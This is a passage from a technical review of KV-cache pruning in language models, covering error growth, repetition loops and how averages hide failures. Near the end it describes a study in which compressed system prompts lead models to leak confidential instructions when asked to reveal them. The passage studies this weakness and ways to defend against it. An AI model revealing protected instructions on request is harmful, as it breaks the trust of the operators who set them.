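No study has run the policies of both groups on the same tasks with the same guard. A decisive test would repeat the hidden-record task on which DefensiveKV far outscored averaging, adding random deletion, a true recent window and Garcia's other policies. Every method would have the same budget and the same guard at both ends, and would choose separately for each head. The needed fact would appear once in some prompts and several times in others.

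If protecting both ends matters more, random deletion should come close to DefensiveKV in every case. If choosing well matters more, random deletion should do much worse when the fact appears only once and catch up as the number of copies grows. The passcode test and Garcia's results at 64,000 tokens make the second outcome more likely.

A further experiment would show why the guard works by comparing a version that protects only the turn markers and the system instruction with one that protects only the words of the question. If the first version stops the repetition but the answers are still wrong, the markers keep the output coherent and the question supplies the content. Running both versions in chunked prefill, with and without a recent window at each block boundary, would connect these results to Locret's.

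## Do errors keep growing as the model writes?

Protecting both ends and scoring the middle well reduce the damage that each deletion causes. Errors may still grow afterwards, because the model computes every new cache entry from a cache that already contains errors. Huang and colleagues blame Locret's failure without a recent window on errors that amplify one another. But other researchers have seen models reach the right answer after reasoning for well over a thousand tokens with only a few hundred entries in the cache.

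### A simple model of growth

Let e(t) be the distance between a pruned model and the same model with a full cache at step t. Part of this deviation carries over to the next step, because the model reads the distorted entries that it has just stored. The missing entries also add a fresh error, d:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d

The factor a determines whether an old deviation shrinks or grows from one step to the next. If d is 0.01 and the deviation starts at zero, it develops as follows:

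| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 19 million |

With a = 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the deviation levels off at d/(1 − a) = 0.1. With a = 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps and keeps growing exponentially.

The values of a and d are invented for illustration, and a real model has no single value for either. Its deviation consists of thousands of numbers in every layer, and it can't grow forever, because the probabilities of the next token can only differ so much. The factor also changes from token to token. Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* that later queries may amplify or dampen an error.

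Even so, the disagreement matters. Under the formula, if a is 0.9, a pruning method that halves the fresh error also halves the final deviation. If a is 1.1, halving the fresh error only delays the same deviation by about seven steps, so a method could do well on answers of 30 tokens and fail on answers of 3,000.

### Drift in hidden states and drift in the text

A pruned model's hidden states can drift from those of the full-cache model while both still write the same text. The text changes only when the pruned model picks a different token, and that change is sudden. Suppose the full-cache model gives one token a probability of 51 percent and another 49 percent, and the model always picks the likelier token. An error of two percentage points can swap them, and every later token is then predicted from different text. If the first token had a probability of 99 percent, an error of 20 points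 would not change the choice.

*RoCoKV* (2026) confirms this pattern in a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on AIME problems. The harm from an attention error depended more on how uncertain the model was at that step than on the size of the error.

Some drift occurs even without pruning. A model with a cache does its arithmetic in a different order from one that recomputes everything, so 16-bit rounding gives slightly different numbers. According to *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), these differences stay in the cache and affect every later step.

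Luo and Yu (2026), in *Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction*, measured both kinds of drift. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 288 documents of roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, pruned the cache once after prefill, and compared the next 128 tokens with those from a full cache. Both versions chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, but the researchers linked the random draws so that the two versions agreed as often as those probabilities allowed. The results for Llama were:

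| Prompt entries kept | Texts that differ by token 32 | Texts that differ by token 128 | Average position of the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, chosen by SnapKV | 61% | 92% | 30 |
| 512, chosen by SnapKV | 92% | 98% | 12 |
| Half, first 4 and most recent | 91% | 98% | 11 |

The averages in the last column cover only the texts that differed at some point. After the first difference, the two texts disagreed at 90 to 96 percent of the remaining positions for every model and method tested. Disagreement also rose with distance from the first difference. For Llama with SnapKV keeping half its cache entries, the chance of a different token was 84 percent over the first 16 positions after that point and 92 percent over positions 49 to 64. Better pruning delayed the first difference but did little to reduce the disagreement that followed.

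High disagreement after the texts split doesn't show that the pruned cache is getting worse. The measure compares the texts position by position, so a sentence with the same meaning that starts one word later counts as different almost throughout. Any model that continues from a different word will also write a different text. A fairer comparison would be with a full-cache model that continues from the same changed word.

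Luo and Yu also made the pruned model follow the full-cache text token by token, so that its text could not drift. In Llama, cutting SnapKV's budget from half the prompt to 512 entries raised the average disagreement by 19.9 percentage points when the model wrote freely and by 9.5 points when it followed the full-cache text. In Qwen, the increases were 16.7 and 12.6 points. So drift in the text accounted for about half of the extra disagreement in Llama and a quarter in Qwen.

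### Evidence that errors grow

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (*GEAR*, March 2024) stored the cache at 2 bits per number and measured how far the model's prediction scores, which determine its token probabilities, moved from those of a 16-bit cache. The gap widened over the course of a worked answer to a school mathematics problem. They explain that each step passes its error on to the next, so even a small error can eventually change the answer.

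The accuracy figures fit this explanation. On these problems, from GSM8K, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 54.2 to 30.2 percent with KIVI, an established 2-bit method. On LongBench, where most answers are short, the same method did not reduce Llama-2-7B's accuracy. With GEAR, which stores small corrections for the rounding errors, Llama-3-8B scored 54.6 percent on GSM8K using a cache 28 percent of its original size.

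The widening gap comes from a single example, and if each version generated its own text, part of the gap reflects different word choices rather than growing errors. Storing the cache at low precision also keeps every entry, so the result may not apply to pruning, which deletes entries.

*KVarN* (2026) examines how such errors build up in Qwen3-4B. The researchers processed a text in blocks, stored each block's cache entries at low precision and computed later blocks from them. Errors pass from layer to layer and on to later tokens, as they do after a deletion, and storing each layer's entries adds more rounding error. The advantage of the researchers' storage method over KIVI grew with the length of the text, as one would expect if the method limits this accumulation.

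Yao and colleagues found that when cache entries are deleted, small errors at each step add up roughly linearly over the answer. A constant error per step is consistent with a value of *a* below 1, but each added token still makes the whole answer less likely to match the full-cache version.

The largest losses come from long answers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, had Llama-3-8B write mathematics answers of about 4,000 tokens. The table shows scores at different shares of the cache, where the full cache scores 46.0:

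| Method | 40% kept | 35% kept | 30% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 39.5 | 28.7 | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| H2O | 32.7 | 25.2 | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| PyramidInfer | 38.3 | 27.7 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| ShotKV | 47.3 | 41.3 | 38.3 | 26.8 |

They describe the loss as more than 20 percent at compression ratios below 30 percent, where the ratio is the share of the cache that remains. Their figures show a steeper fall, with the three existing methods already down 25 to 31 points at 30 percent, more than half of the full-cache score. On another mathematics test, which put 50 worked examples in the prompt and asked for one solution, StreamingLLM and H2O lost only 3 to 4 points at the same ratio. The longer answers in the first test are a likely reason for the difference, but the tasks also differ.

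ShotKV, the researchers' own method, lost much less on answers of the same length. It prunes the prompt only once, keeping or deleting each worked example as a whole, and prunes the answer separately, so later pruning can't remove more of the prompt. Protecting the prompt also helped most in the reasoning tests of *Random Attention*. Much of the collapse therefore depended on which entries the system deleted and when.

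Hwang and colleagues varied the limit on output length on MATH-500 problems while pruning the cache of the model's own output to about a twelfth. On one model, raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens increased SnapKV's loss relative to the full cache from 16.8 to 25.4 points. A higher limit also lets the full-cache model finish more problems, which could explain part of the increase. Their proposed rule, which deletes the entries whose absence would change the next-token probabilities least, kept the loss between 3.8 and 5.8 points. Such a stable loss would be unlikely if errors grew regardless of which entries the system deletes.

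### Evidence that models can cope

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, tested much smaller caches, with budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens and answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Their eight benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500), reading comprehension (DROP and ReClor), logic (FOLIO and StrategyQA) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA). They compared StreamingLLM, H2O, R-KV, KNorm and SnapKV-D. KNorm deletes the entries with the longest key vectors, and SnapKV-D extends SnapKV to decoding by rescoring the cache every 128 steps.

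SnapKV-D and H2O did best on the four reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the average length of its MATH-500 answers over all four budgets:

| Method | GSM8K, 128 tokens | GSM8K, 512 tokens | MATH-500, 128 tokens | MATH-500, 512 tokens | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 70 | 70 | 46 | 46 | 1,727 |
| SnapKV-D | 72 | 72 | 42 | 41 | 1,790 |
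| H2O | 37 | 61 | 20 | 36 | 1,764 |
| StreamingLLM | 6 | 56 | 3 | 29 | 1,655 |
| R-KV | 5 | 17 | 3 | 2 | not reported |
| KNorm | 0 | 28 | 0 | 6 | 2,001 |

With SnapKV-D and a budget of 128, the model wrote answers more than ten times as long as its budget and lost at most a few points. That would have been impossible if errors had grown by 10 percent per step. For Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't write long reasoning before it answers, the best method depended on the task.

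SnapKV-D's scores call for some caution because they hardly change with the budget. Cache growth between prunings doesn't explain this. SnapKV-D prunes every 128 steps, so a cache with a budget of 128 can grow to about 256 tokens, but pruning every 16 steps still gave 71 percent. However, the scores would also be flat and close to those of the full cache if the software had failed to prune, and the paper's memory measurements can't rule this out because they leave out SnapKV-D. In the tests by Bui and colleagues, ordinary SnapKV failed almost completely on AIME problems with a budget of 512. H2O's results are more typical, because its accuracy rises with the budget.

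Pruning also changed answer length. KNorm's MATH-500 answers averaged 1,967 to 2,001 tokens on three reasoning models, close to the limit of 2,048, compared with 1,616 to 1,729 for the full cache. In one answer, on a budget of 256, the model kept working out how many small stickers a large button was worth and never answered the question. StreamingLLM's answers were shorter than the full cache's on all three models, so pruning doesn't always make a model write more. The token limit cuts off the longest answers, so these tests can't show what happens to errors over tens of thousands of tokens.

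*AbridgeKV* (2026) limited answers to 32,000 tokens. With R-KV and a budget of 4,096, 32 percent of answers reached that limit. The paper's own model learned in training to store its reasoning in the cache entries of special pause tokens. With a quarter of the cache, it scored 43.0, compared with 43.8 for the full cache. Its answers were about as long as the full-cache model's, so it did not keep its accuracy by writing more.

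Locret's success after about a thousand rounds of pruning also suggests that errors can level off.

### Checking a pruned model at every step

In *Generic, Not Wrong*, Shamil and Arefeen (2026) tested LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about video. Each video fills 1,152 cache positions, and they kept between a half and a sixteenth of them after prefill, along with all the text. They recorded what the full-cache model wrote, then replayed that text through the pruned model and checked at each step whether its preferred next token matched the full-cache model's.

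In descriptions of up to 128 tokens, the model's preferred token differed from its choice with the full cache at 4 to 6 percent of steps when the cache kept half of its video entries, and at about 12 percent when it kept a sixteenth. The first difference typically came 11 to 16 percent of the way through the text with half the entries and 7 percent with a sixteenth.

Rare differences are enough to change a text that the model writes freely. If each step had an independent 12 percent chance of a different choice, a run of 20 tokens would match the full-cache text only 8 percent of the time. When a sixteenth of the cache entries remained, the pruned and full-cache versions of the study's short video captions shared 38 to 43 percent of their distinct words. The pruned captions were also vaguer. With the full cache, the wording of 33.0 percent of captions matched the reference descriptions of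 their own video better than those of 997 other videos. With the pruned cache, this share fell to between 15.4 and 22.4 percent. Shortening the full-cache captions to the length of the pruned ones lowered it by only about 3 percentage points.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed within 2.5 points of the 51.5 percent reached with the full cache. Between 12 and 27 percent of the answers changed, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

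Local errors stayed moderate in the replay, but the reported rate is an average over the whole description, so it doesn't show whether disagreements were spread evenly or concentrated at the end.

### When repetition feeds itself

Repetition is the clearest case of an error that sustains itself. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to attention heads that concentrate on a short stretch of recent text. Suppose the last 20 tokens repeat the 20 before them. The current query is nearly the same as the query 20 steps earlier, and each recent key is nearly the same as the key 20 positions before it. With rotary position encoding, attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and these distances are the same too. The head therefore produces almost the same output as it did 20 steps earlier, and the model picks the same token. Over the next 20 steps, this adds another copy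 of the loop to the cache.

Pruning by attention makes a repetition loop worse. The repeated tokens receive high attention scores, so the system keeps them and deletes the more varied text that might have led the model out of the loop.

In the simple model, a value of a below 1 can also do harm. When the language model is stuck in a loop, small departures from the repeated text fade, so it falls back into repetition. Xu and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind, but they assume that such departures shrink and don't prove it.

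To study loops, they wrote prompts designed to cause them. One set asks the model to extract data from news articles in a strict format, and the other asks it to draft, correct and expand a text over and over. Two small models could write up to 2,500 tokens, and every pruning method had a budget of 1,024. A run counted as a loop if it used few distinct tokens, compressed to a small fraction of its size and lasted almost to the limit. The table gives the percentage of runs that looped:

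| Method | Data extraction, Qwen3-1.7B | Data extraction, Llama-3.2-1B | Repeated revision, Qwen3-1.7B | Repeated revision, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| StreamingLLM | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| H2O | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| LoopGuard | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Nearly every full-cache run looped, so repetition can occur without a gap in the context. H2O had the highest loop rates on the revision prompts and produced the most repetitive text overall, which fits the explanation that pruning by attention strengthens loops.

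LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs of repetition: few distinct tokens, text that compresses very well, and a long run of predictions with more than 90 percent confidence. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse, evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some of the recent tokens.

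The loop rates slightly overstate LoopGuard's success, because a run that stops early can't count as a loop, and LoopGuard's runs averaged about 1,300 to 1,500 tokens. But about half the tokens in those runs were distinct, compared with at most 12 percent for the other methods. LoopGuard also scored 53.6 on a question-answering task from LongBench, compared with 50.5 for the full cache, so its pruning didn't make answers worse on that task.

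The timing of pruning and the choice of entries both mattered. The models still looped in 79.8 percent of runs when the method pruned all the time, and in 35.4 percent when it reacted to high confidence alone. The complete method still intervened 4.8 times per run on average, which suggests that the models often slipped back towards repetition.

### A recent window also keeps recent mistakes

LoopGuard prevents a collapse by deleting some of the recent tokens that most pruning methods keep. A fixed window keeps the latest tokens whether they are useful or corrupted. If a model repeats a 20-token phrase, a 128-token window soon holds six copies of it and almost nothing else. A wrong number or a false step in a proof also remains available as the model writes the next tokens, while older text that contradicts it may be gone.

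This risk depends on the stage. During chunked prefill, as in Locret, the window holds text from the prompt. The cache entries for that text may be distorted, but the model didn't write it, so it can't have introduced mistakes into it. During decoding, the window fills with the model's own output, including its errors.

Deleting all the recent text would bring back the original problem, since the model needs it to finish its sentence. LoopGuard keeps part of it. Garcia's unprotected caches also produced endless repetition, but protecting both the first and last tokens nearly stopped it. Keeping a window of recent tokens therefore helps when a gap cuts the model off from its immediate context, but can do harm once that context has become repetitive. A pruning method needs a way to distinguish these cases, such as LoopGuard's warning signs.

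### Measuring growth directly

Most of these experiments report accuracy, which reflects the carried-over error and the fresh error together. Researchers could answer the question more directly by replaying the full-cache text through a pruned model and recording the gap in hidden states at every position and layer. Huang and colleagues' error curves for Locret follow a single prompt token through the layers, so they don't show how the gap changes as the model writes.

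The curve could rise even if old errors do not amplify themselves, because with a fixed budget the system deletes a growing share of the text, so the fresh error d may rise too. An experiment could separate the two effects by restoring all the deleted entries partway through the replay while keeping the distorted entries stored since the first deletion. Missing entries would then add no further error, leaving only the carried-over part. If the gap shrank over the next few hundred tokens, a would be below 1, and if it widened, a would be above 1. Running the test after 500 tokens and again after 10,000, with and without a recent window, would show whether long answers or missing recent tokens change the result.

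Replay can't measure the harm caused when a pruned model's text diverges, so the same models would also have to write freely. Researchers could run the same problems with several length limits, record how many answers reach each limit, and mark where each answer first differs from the full-cache version. As a baseline, a full-cache model should continue from the same changed token. If the full-cache model reaches the right answer more often than the pruned model, the pruned cache is making the mistake worse. If both do equally well, pruning caused the initial mistake but didn't make it worse afterward.

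## Do average scores show whether a pruned model can be relied on?

Most studies of pruning report a single average score on a benchmark such as LongBench, and pruning often barely lowers it. A user who depends on a single answer, such as a program that has to run, also needs to know how often pruning turns a right answer into a wrong one, and on which questions.

### The case for trusting the average

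*Exploring a Layer-Wise Design Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) compares pruning methods with Llama-3.1-8B on 21 LongBench tasks. The full cache averages 38.99. The columns give the average number of tokens kept per layer:

| Method | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE | 32.12 | 34.62 | 36.35 | 37.57 |
| PyramidKV | 31.79 | 34.16 | 35.81 | 37.14 |
| SnapKV | 32.25 | 34.58 | 35.94 | 36.99 |
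| H2O | 29.07 | 31.34 | 32.79 | 34.72 |

With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the first three methods keep 95 to 96 percent of the full-cache score, and the loss grows smoothly as the budget shrinks. DefensiveKV lost about 5 percent with a fifth of the cache.

Some evidence also suggests that methods already choose entries nearly as well as possible for a known query. *DropKV* scores each entry by the error that deleting it alone would cause. On small sets of entries, the researchers tried every possible choice to find the smallest possible error in the attention output. DropKV's error was typically no more than 1.16 times this minimum, and at most 1.43 times in 95 percent of cases. But even the minimum error can be large enough to change an answer.

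For a service that handles millions of separate questions, the average is a sensible measure. If pruning lowers it by two points but lets each processor serve several times as many users, pruning may be worthwhile. A few pruned versions of Qwen2.5-14B even scored slightly higher than the model with its full cache, which Bilal and colleagues attributed to the removal of distracting text or to chance.

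### Averages over unlike tasks

A pruning method can do very badly on one task and still have a good average score. In *LKV* (2026), keeping 15 percent of the cache lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on LongBench's summary-matching task from 99.50 to 44.65 under PyramidKV and to 29.00 under DuoAttention. Spread over LongBench's sixteen tasks, these losses lower the average by only 3.4 and 4.4 points.

No method is best at everything, either. Garg, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *QEvict*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER prompts of 32,000 tokens with a fifth of the cache. One task asks for a single record among many similar ones, and another for the most common words in a long list:

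| Method | One record among many | Most common words |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 99.40 | 45.22 |
| DefensiveKV | 97.00 | 22.94 |
| QEvict | 77.80 | 43.98 |
| SnapKV | 72.80 | 14.56 |
| CriticalKV | 19.40 | 26.80 |

DefensiveKV finds the record almost every time, as in its own tests, but it loses half its score on the word list. The record takes up a few tokens, which a good scoring rule can keep, whereas counting words depends on the whole text. QEvict does well at counting because it stores part of the older text at low precision instead of deleting it.

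Pruning before the question arrives hurts methods such as SnapKV and can change which method scores best. *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared published methods with three simple rules: random deletion, KNorm, and keeping the first tokens and a recent window. The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and RULER prompts of about 8,000 tokens. SnapKV beat the best simple rule by 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the question was in the text before pruning, but scored 0.066 below the best simple rule when the question arrived after pruning. In the second case, the best simple rule was usually keeping the first tokens and a recent window.

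In most published tests, the question is available when the cache is pruned, but a company that prunes a long contract once and then answers many questions about it has to prune without them. In one retrieval test that kept a tenth of the cache, Qwen2.5-7B with SnapKV scored 0.230 when the question was available during pruning and 0.077 when it was not, compared with 0.993 for the full cache. With KeyDiff, which ignores the question and keeps the tokens whose keys differ most from the average key, the model scored 0.663 when the question was not available.

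### Right answers that become wrong

Even on one task, the average can hide losses on individual questions. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined the LongBench items on which the full-cache model did at least as well as its average. Compression lowered the score by more than 10 percent on many of them, even with methods whose average loss was small. On the code items with such losses, the score fell from 97.0 to 61.3 with StreamingLLM and to 57.2 with H2O. Because the paper selected these items for their failures, the figures show how severe failures can be but not how common they are.

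In *KVDiagnosis*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common they are. They ran Qwen3-8B on 2,600 questions from four sources: RULER prompts of 8,000 tokens, RULER prompts of 16,000 tokens, questions about scientific papers (Qasper), and questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA). They ran each question once with the full cache and then with eight compression methods at up to three strengths, for 59,800 compressed runs. Six of the methods delete tokens, one shortens the key vectors, and one stores the cache at lower precision.

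In 48,898 of the runs, the full-cache model had answered the question correctly. The compressed model got 12,520 of these wrong, or 26 percent. That isn't the risk of a typical pruned model, because more than half of the failures come from StreamingLLM and from two settings at which the other kinds of compression collapse. The best token-deleting methods did much better. The table gives the average score, for which the full cache reaches 90.0, and the percentage of right answers lost, both pooled from the paper's results for each source:

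| Method | Score, 75% kept | Answers lost | Score, 50% kept | Answers lost | Score, 25% kept | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOVA | 89.8 | 1.1 | 88.3 | 4.5 | 79.1 | 19.1 |
| Ada-KV | 89.8 | 1.3 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| SnapKV | 89.7 | 2.0 | 86.2 | 7.5 | 78.5 | 20.5 |

With half the cache, TOVA loses about one right answer in 22, although its average score is less than two points below the full cache's. The measures differ because the average gives partial credit and includes answers that improved, while only completely right answers count as right. With three quarters of the cache, TOVA, Ada-KV and SnapKV have almost identical averages, but SnapKV loses nearly twice as many right answers as TOVA.

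Pruning methods with similar average scores can also fail on different questions. For each source and pruning strength, the researchers divided the number of questions both SnapKV and TOVA got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The result was 0.385 or less in 11 of 12 cases. On the shorter RULER prompts with a quarter of the cache, SnapKV lost 246 right answers and TOVA lost 213. With a ratio of at most 0.385, they shared at most about 127 of these losses, so at least 86 of TOVA's were on questions SnapKV still got right. Switching methods can therefore fix some answers and break others, even if the average doesn't change.

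A good score at one setting doesn't show that the model will still work when the cache is compressed further. ThinK, which shortens keys, matched the full cache on RULER when it kept 75 percent of each key but scored zero when it kept half. Storing the cache at 4 bits per number gave an average score of 89.3, and 2 bits gave 14.6.

### Finding out why an answer failed

For each failure, the KVDiagnosis researchers tried to establish what had gone wrong, using the passages that contain the answer, which they call the evidence. They asked whether those passages survived, whether the model still considered the right answer likely, and whether it still attended to the passages. They measured this in several ways, including:

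- **Evidence coverage:** the share of evidence passages that survive, averaged over all heads and layers. A passage counts as surviving in a head if at least half its tokens are still there.
- **Likelihood drift:** how much less probable the correct answer becomes. The researchers replay the correct answer through both models and compare the average negative logarithm of the probability per token. An increase of 1 means that a typical token of the right answer is about 2.7 times less likely.
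- **Attention retention:** the attention that the answer gives to the evidence, divided by the same figure for the full cache.

Fixed thresholds then sorted the 12,520 failures:

| Finding | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of the evidence covered | 5,047 | 40.3% |
| Between 50 and 90 percent covered | 2,866 | 22.9% |
| At least 90 percent covered, but the right answer much less likely | 19 | 0.2% |
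| No tokens deleted, but the right answer much less likely | 2,126 | 17.0% |
| Evidence available, but attention to it less than half of normal | 104 | 0.8% |
| Evidence available and the right answer still likely | 405 | 3.2% |
| Several of these signs at once, or none | 1,953 | 15.6% |

Lost evidence is by far the most common finding, which supports the view that pruned models often fail because the system deleted the wrong entries. But models also answer correctly with much of the evidence gone, so low coverage doesn't always lead to failure. When the researchers compared failures with successful runs of the same kind, the failed run had lost more coverage about 75 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. The best measures of the model's predictions told the two apart about 87 percent of the time. These measures require the correct answer, so a user can apply them in testing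 but not to a new question.

In the 104 failures where the evidence was available but the model gave it little attention, the model should recover if it attends to the evidence more. The researchers tested this on the 96 failures they could reproduce by raising the scores of the evidence tokens so that each counted four times as much in the softmax sum, leaving the cache and everything else unchanged. This corrected 28 of the 96 answers. The same boost to an equal number of unrelated tokens corrected 6, and boosting the evidence in 92 runs that had already succeeded made 3 of them fail.

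The test shows that weak attention to surviving evidence caused some of these failures, but extra attention fixed only 28 failures out of 12,520. Using it as a repair requires knowing which tokens hold the answer, and it can't help when the system has deleted the evidence.

The failures can be hard to notice because a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right one. In one run, KeyDiff kept three quarters of the cache, including almost all the evidence, but the model still got three characters wrong when copying a 36-character identifier. In another, a method that deletes whole chunks of text changed a correct numerical answer of 15 to 10.

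### Instructions that the model stops following

A missing instruction can change how a model behaves in every answer, whereas a missing fact gives a wrong answer. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested this on 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language. They ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with the pruning methods StreamingLLM, SnapKV, TOVA, H2O and KNorm.

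Different kinds of instructions failed at different rates. When StreamingLLM pruned prompts with several instructions, the model almost always used the required language at light compression, but it quickly got worse at this as more was deleted. As compression increased, the ranking of instruction types by accuracy also changed sooner for these prompts than for prompts with a single instruction. Differences in difficulty alone shouldn't make the number of instructions matter so much. The researchers conclude that pruning also removes more of some instructions than of others.

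As a practical case, the researchers used system prompts, the instructions that a company places before every conversation. Each prompt contained a task instruction and told the model to keep its instructions private. The researchers pruned only the system prompt, then either gave the model its task or asked it to reveal its instructions, and measured how much of the task instruction reappeared in the reply.

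When the privacy rule came first, the models still followed the task instruction well at high compression, but they began to reveal that instruction. With StreamingLLM, leakage was low at light compression and rose sharply as more of the cache was deleted. It fell again at very high compression because the model no longer had enough of its instructions to repeat them. An average score for task performance would have shown little sign that the privacy rule was failing.

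The order of the task instruction and the privacy rule mattered a great deal. When the task instruction came first, the models' ability to follow it dropped quickly. StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O kept more of whichever part came later. StreamingLLM does this by design, and SnapKV does it because its scoring queries come from the end of the text. TOVA kept more of the privacy rule in both orders. KNorm deleted almost equally from both parts but still did badly, because it chose poorly which tokens to keep in each.

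Suppose a privacy rule of 60 tokens comes before a task instruction of 140, and the system may keep 100. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 96, so only 4 tokens of the privacy rule survive. Chen and colleagues propose fair eviction, which keeps the same fraction of each part:

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n_X and n_Y are the lengths of the two parts, and b_X and b_Y are the numbers of tokens kept from each. In the example, the privacy rule would keep about 30 tokens and the task instruction about 70. The pruning method still chooses which tokens to keep, but it ranks the tokens in each part separately. SnapKV, for instance, scores each part with queries from that part's last tokens, so the later instruction can't affect which tokens are kept from the earlier one.

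The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, which always keeps the central words of the privacy rule and lets the method prune the rest. To compare the remedies, they averaged the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, with equal weight. The table gives the improvement over ordinary pruning in points out of 100, averaged over settings that delete 40 to 70 percent of the entries:

| Method | Llama-3, fair eviction | Llama-3, words kept | Qwen2.5, fair eviction | Qwen2.5, words kept |
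|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 22.0 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| SnapKV | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| TOVA | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| H2O | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| KNorm | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.2 |

Fair eviction helps StreamingLLM most, because that method had the strongest bias towards the later part. For the other methods, the gains are small and in several cases no larger than their variation between compression levels. The combined score can also improve when task accuracy falls slightly, because a large drop in leakage can outweigh the loss. In the researchers' curves, fair eviction slightly lowered task accuracy.

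Both remedies require knowing where each instruction begins and ends, and fair eviction treats all instructions as equally important. A system could take these boundaries from the structure of a system prompt, but they would be harder to find in a conversation that is still growing. Garcia's rule of protecting 26 tokens at each end wouldn't be enough, because the privacy rule in these tests is several sentences long.

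When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models broke the privacy rule and revealed their instructions even with the full cache. Testing only the pruned model would have made pruning look like the cause.

### Code that drifts away from the task

Long outputs with an exact format are the hardest case for a pruned model, because one wrong token can spoil the whole output. *VeriCache*, by Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a request to add a feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. With its full cache, the model wrote correct code. When the cache was cut to a quarter with KVzip, which scores entries by how much they help the model reconstruct the text, the code started well but was clearly wrong after about 200 lines.

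This is one example, but the researchers found the same pattern in two benchmarks with Qwen3-Coder-30B, one on changing real software and the other on calling external tools. They scored the outputs with F1 and with strict tests. The code test checked whether the output had the valid format of a code change, and the tool test checked whether every name and argument in the calls was correct. With a quarter of the cache, F1 stayed above 75 percent of its full-cache level, but the share of validly formatted code changes fell almost to zero and the share of correct tool calls fell below 10 percent.

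Small errors add up over a long answer. Here the compressed model gave each of the full-cache model's tokens about 98 percent of its original probability, so it was only about 0.3 percent as likely as the full-cache model to produce the same 250 tokens. That may not matter for a summary, but a computer program leaves less room for variation.

### Checking the output against the full cache

VeriCache uses the pruned cache to write quickly and the full cache to correct it. The processor's fast memory holds the pruned cache, and the computer's main memory holds the full one. The system then repeats these steps:

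1. The model writes a draft of, say, 30 tokens using the pruned cache.
2. The system copies the full cache into fast memory.
3. The model processes all 30 draft tokens in a single pass with the full cache. This gives the token that the full-cache model would have chosen at each position.
4. The system accepts the draft up to the first difference, replaces the wrong token with the full-cache choice and discards the rest. If every token matches, it accepts them all and gains one extra token from the same pass.
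5. The next draft starts from the corrected text.

If the model always picks its most likely token, the output matches what the full cache would have produced, apart from tiny variations caused by the hardware. If it samples randomly, a standard method of accepting and rejecting tokens preserves the full cache's probabilities rather than the exact text.

The checking pass is fast because the model can process the drafted tokens in parallel instead of one after another. This saves time only if most of the draft is right. When the pruned model kept a quarter of the cache and wrote drafts of 30 tokens, the system accepted about 19 tokens per round for Qwen-32B and 23 for Llama-70B. When a small separate model wrote the drafts, the system accepted about 3 and 10. The pruned model writes better drafts because it is the same model that checks them, with fewer cache entries.

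The main overhead is moving the full cache back and forth. Yao and colleagues give an example with ten requests to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, where each full cache takes up 4 GB and each pruned cache 1 GB. Copying one full cache takes about 80 milliseconds, more than twice as long as writing a token. If all ten requests needed checking at once, copying would take about 800 milliseconds. VeriCache therefore spreads the checks out, one every three steps, and copies each cache while the model keeps drafting for the other requests.

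The memory needed in this example, given that the weights take 50 GB, is:

| Set-up | Fast memory | Main memory for caches |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache only | 90 GB | none |
| Pruned cache only | 60 GB | none |
| VeriCache | 64 GB | 40 GB |

VeriCache retains most of the saving in fast memory because it holds only one full cache there at a time. But it stores both the full and pruned caches, so it needs more memory in total than a system that doesn't prune. It suits a server with plenty of main memory and a fast connection to it. It can't check a system such as Locret, which never builds the full cache.

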